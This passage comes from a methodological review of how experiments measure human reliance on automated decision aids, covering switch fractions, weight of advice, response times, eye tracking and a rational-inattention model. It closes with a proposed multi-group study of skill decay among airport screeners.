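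If all six errors were misses, there would be three times as many misses, but people respond differently to an aid that makes only one kind of error. Matzen and colleagues left the 95% aid out of Experiment 3 because it made too few errors to divide into different mixes. Another option is to show each of several hundred people a long run of correct output followed by a single error. This keeps errors rare and gives a good estimate for the group, but almost no information about any one person.

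### Decisions before and after advice

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They can ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the first answers also let researchers calculate how well an ideal combination of person and aid would have done.

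Researchers can learn little about reliance from cases where a person's first answer already matches the advice, since the person may have ignored the aid. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures reliance only in cases where the first answer and the advice differ. A common measure is the switch fraction, the share of these cases in which the person adopts the advice. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, is told 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

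Neither figure measures whether changing the answer was a good idea. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measuring reliance on good advice separately from reliance on bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by counting how often people switch to wrong advice and how often they refuse to switch to right advice.

A hypothetical example shows why a single number is not enough. Ann and Ben each judge 100 scans as healthy or diseased, and each is initially right on 70. Their aid is right on 80. It disagrees with each of them on 38 scans and is right on 24 of those.

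| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches (wrong to right) | 12 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Harmful switches (right to wrong) | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Final score | 75 | 75 |
| Right after a disagreement | 19 of 38 | 19 of 38 |

Ann accepts half of the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice, so she needs help recognising errors. Ben is much better at telling good advice from bad but is too reluctant to take it, and he could gain by trusting the aid more.

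In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right on 75% of trials, and people overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Breaking the advice into parts and explaining it raised "appropriate reliance" (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) from 61.8% to 66.9%. People were following the advice more often, but were no better at telling when it was wrong. Following it every time would have scored 75%, so a higher score on this measure doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

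Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), one approach includes cases where a person starts with the correct answer, sees correct advice and keeps their answer, while another leaves these cases out. Reporting the raw counts of helpful and harmful switches between answers lets readers apply either definition.

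Asking participants for an answer before they see the aid's marks can also change the behaviour being studied. In Kunar's study, students missed fewer cancers when they answered first. If an aid will show its marks immediately in practice, a separate group judging the same cases without it gives a better estimate of what people would have decided alone.

### Response times and eye movements

Answers alone don't show why somebody missed a target. Response times can help, because a quick wrong answer suggests that the person didn't check, while a slow one suggests that they searched and failed. In Patton's experiment, some participants also saw a sentence explaining why the aid had highlighted a ship. They paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the step before, so they had probably read it. The explanation raised their trust ratings but not their accuracy.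 Without the timings, the researchers might have concluded that people had overlooked it.

A long response can also mean that the participant was confused or had left the room. Some online participants in the letter search took more than ten minutes over a single image. Researchers usually discard extreme times, but this can remove careful work too. Many images in Experiment 2 needed only a glance at a correct box, so a thorough search could look like an outlier. Matzen and colleagues therefore kept every response between half a second and 15 seconds. The usual cut-off of three standard deviations would have removed another 145 responses, 115 of them to images with a wrong box or none. The groups with the most accurate aids would have lost the most responses, which would have made their participants look less careful than they were.

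Eye tracking also shows where people looked. A radiologist who misses a tumour may never have looked at it, glanced at it without recognising it, or studied it and decided it was harmless. She might need a more systematic search in the first case and more practice with tumours in the others. But people can look at something without thinking about it, and can notice something at the edge of their vision. The equipment also tends to keep studies small. The crime-linkage study tracked six analysts, and the study of yellow squares around letters tracked 20 students.

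### Why accuracy and effort need separate measures

An aid can make people more accurate while making them work harder. *Human and Machine*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, explains this with a model of "rational inattention", in which people attend to information only when they expect it to be worth the effort.

In the model, a person answers "yes" or "no" to each case, and a right answer is worth 1. She starts with a belief μ, the chance that the right answer is "yes", and can study the case at a cost of λ per unit of information. Studying is worthwhile only if μ lies between two limits:

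1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1) < μ < e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Outside these limits, she gives the more likely answer without looking. Inside them, she studies just enough to raise her accuracy to the upper limit. If λ is 1, the limits are 27% and 73%.

A machine then examines part of the evidence for her. A "no" from the machine rules out a target, while a "yes" makes one more likely but not certain. The table applies the formulas in the paper's *Electronic Companion*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, to two invented sets of 1,000 cases, with λ = 1.

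| | 200 targets, alone | 200 targets, with machine | 400 targets, alone | 400 targets, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases she studies | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Right answers | 800 | 892 | 731 | 900 |
| False alarms | 0 | 54 | 76 | 100 |
| Misses | 200 | 54 | 193 | 0 |

When 200 of 1,000 cases contain a target, a person working alone does best by answering "no" every time. If a machine first clears 600 cases, half of the remaining 400 contain a target. These 400 are worth studying, so she works harder than before and answers "yes" to some of them, which produces her first false alarms.

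With 400 targets, she would study every case if she worked alone. The machine clears 500 cases and leaves her 500, of which 80% contain a target. That is above the upper limit, so she says "yes" to all of them without looking. Her effort falls to zero and her accuracy rises, but she again raises more false alarms.

A researcher who measured only accuracy would see an improvement in both sets and miss the extra false alarms. One who measured only time would think the aid had hindered the participant in the first set. According to *Human and Machine*, an aid adds effort when attention is already scarce, for instance under time pressure or when multitasking. This makes sense because a person in that position would otherwise not have looked at all.

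ESMT Berlin's press release *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023) says that machine learning always improves the accuracy of human decisions. Boyacı and colleagues proved this for an ideal user who knows exactly how far to trust the machine, so the proof does not show how actual workers perform. People often don't know how far to trust it, and advice made Suresh's participants less accurate at judging crowds.

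### One study for all four questions

A single experiment could answer all four questions if it combined these methods. Nuclear specialists are too scarce for a large study, but airport screeners could be the experts, since Huegli and colleagues recruited 112 of them. The study would need about 320 screeners and 320 other adults. A random half of the screeners and a random half of the other adults would look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, and the rest would look for a T among Ls. Half of each of these four groups, also chosen at random, would have a simulated aid, which makes eight groups of 80.

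| Stage | What participants do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unaided tests on their own task, a similar task and a distant one | 60 minutes |
| Four weekly sessions | Search 300 images per session, with or without the aid | 4 × 40 minutes |
| Straight after the last session | The same kinds of test, with new items | 60 minutes |
| Six weeks later | The same kinds of test, with new items | 60 minutes |

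The similar task could use images from a different scanner or a search for a different letter, and the distant task could test reasoning and working memory. The aid would be right on 95% of the 1,200 images and make 20 errors of each type. Participants would click on the target, so a lucky answer to a combined error would not count. For a random tenth of the images, aided participants would answer both before and after seeing the aid's output. Paying participants for right answers in the unaided tests would make it less likely that low effort is mistaken for lost skill.

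| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Aided accuracy | Aided and unaided groups on all 1,200 images, and the aid alone |
| Catching errors | Aided and unaided groups on the 60 images the aid gets wrong |
| Unaided skill | Changes in the two groups' test scores on their own task |
| Carry-over | Changes in the two groups' test scores on the similar and distant tasks |

Researchers could distinguish skill decay from missed learning if they had both starting scores and an unaided group. A gap between the aided and unaided groups that appeared right after the last session but was gone six weeks later would suggest a temporary disruption. Comparing screeners with other adults would show whether the aid affects the two groups differently, but it would not show that expertise is the reason, because screeners may also try harder.

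If a fifth of the participants drop out and starting scores have a correlation of 0.6 with later ones, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.4 standard deviations in one group, such as screeners searching bags. Combining all the groups would reduce the smallest loss it could detect with the same probability to 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the exam loss in Turkey. The combined figure matters most for the distant task, where any effect is likely to be small.

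Each of the 640 participants would spend five hours and 40 minutes on the study, about 3,600 hours in total. Wu and colleagues paid $9 plus a bonus of up to $3.50 for a typical 56 minutes of participation. At those rates, the 320 non-screeners would cost roughly $17,000 to $25,000. Airports would have to release the screeners from duty for a total of about 1,800 hours, close to a full working year for one person.

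Four weeks is probably too short to erode a skill that screeners have built over years, especially as they would still search bags at work between sessions. Finding no loss would therefore be only mildly reassuring. To test for slow decay, airports would have to introduce the aid at randomly chosen checkpoints for a year or more and give the same unaided tests to screeners at checkpoints with and without it.
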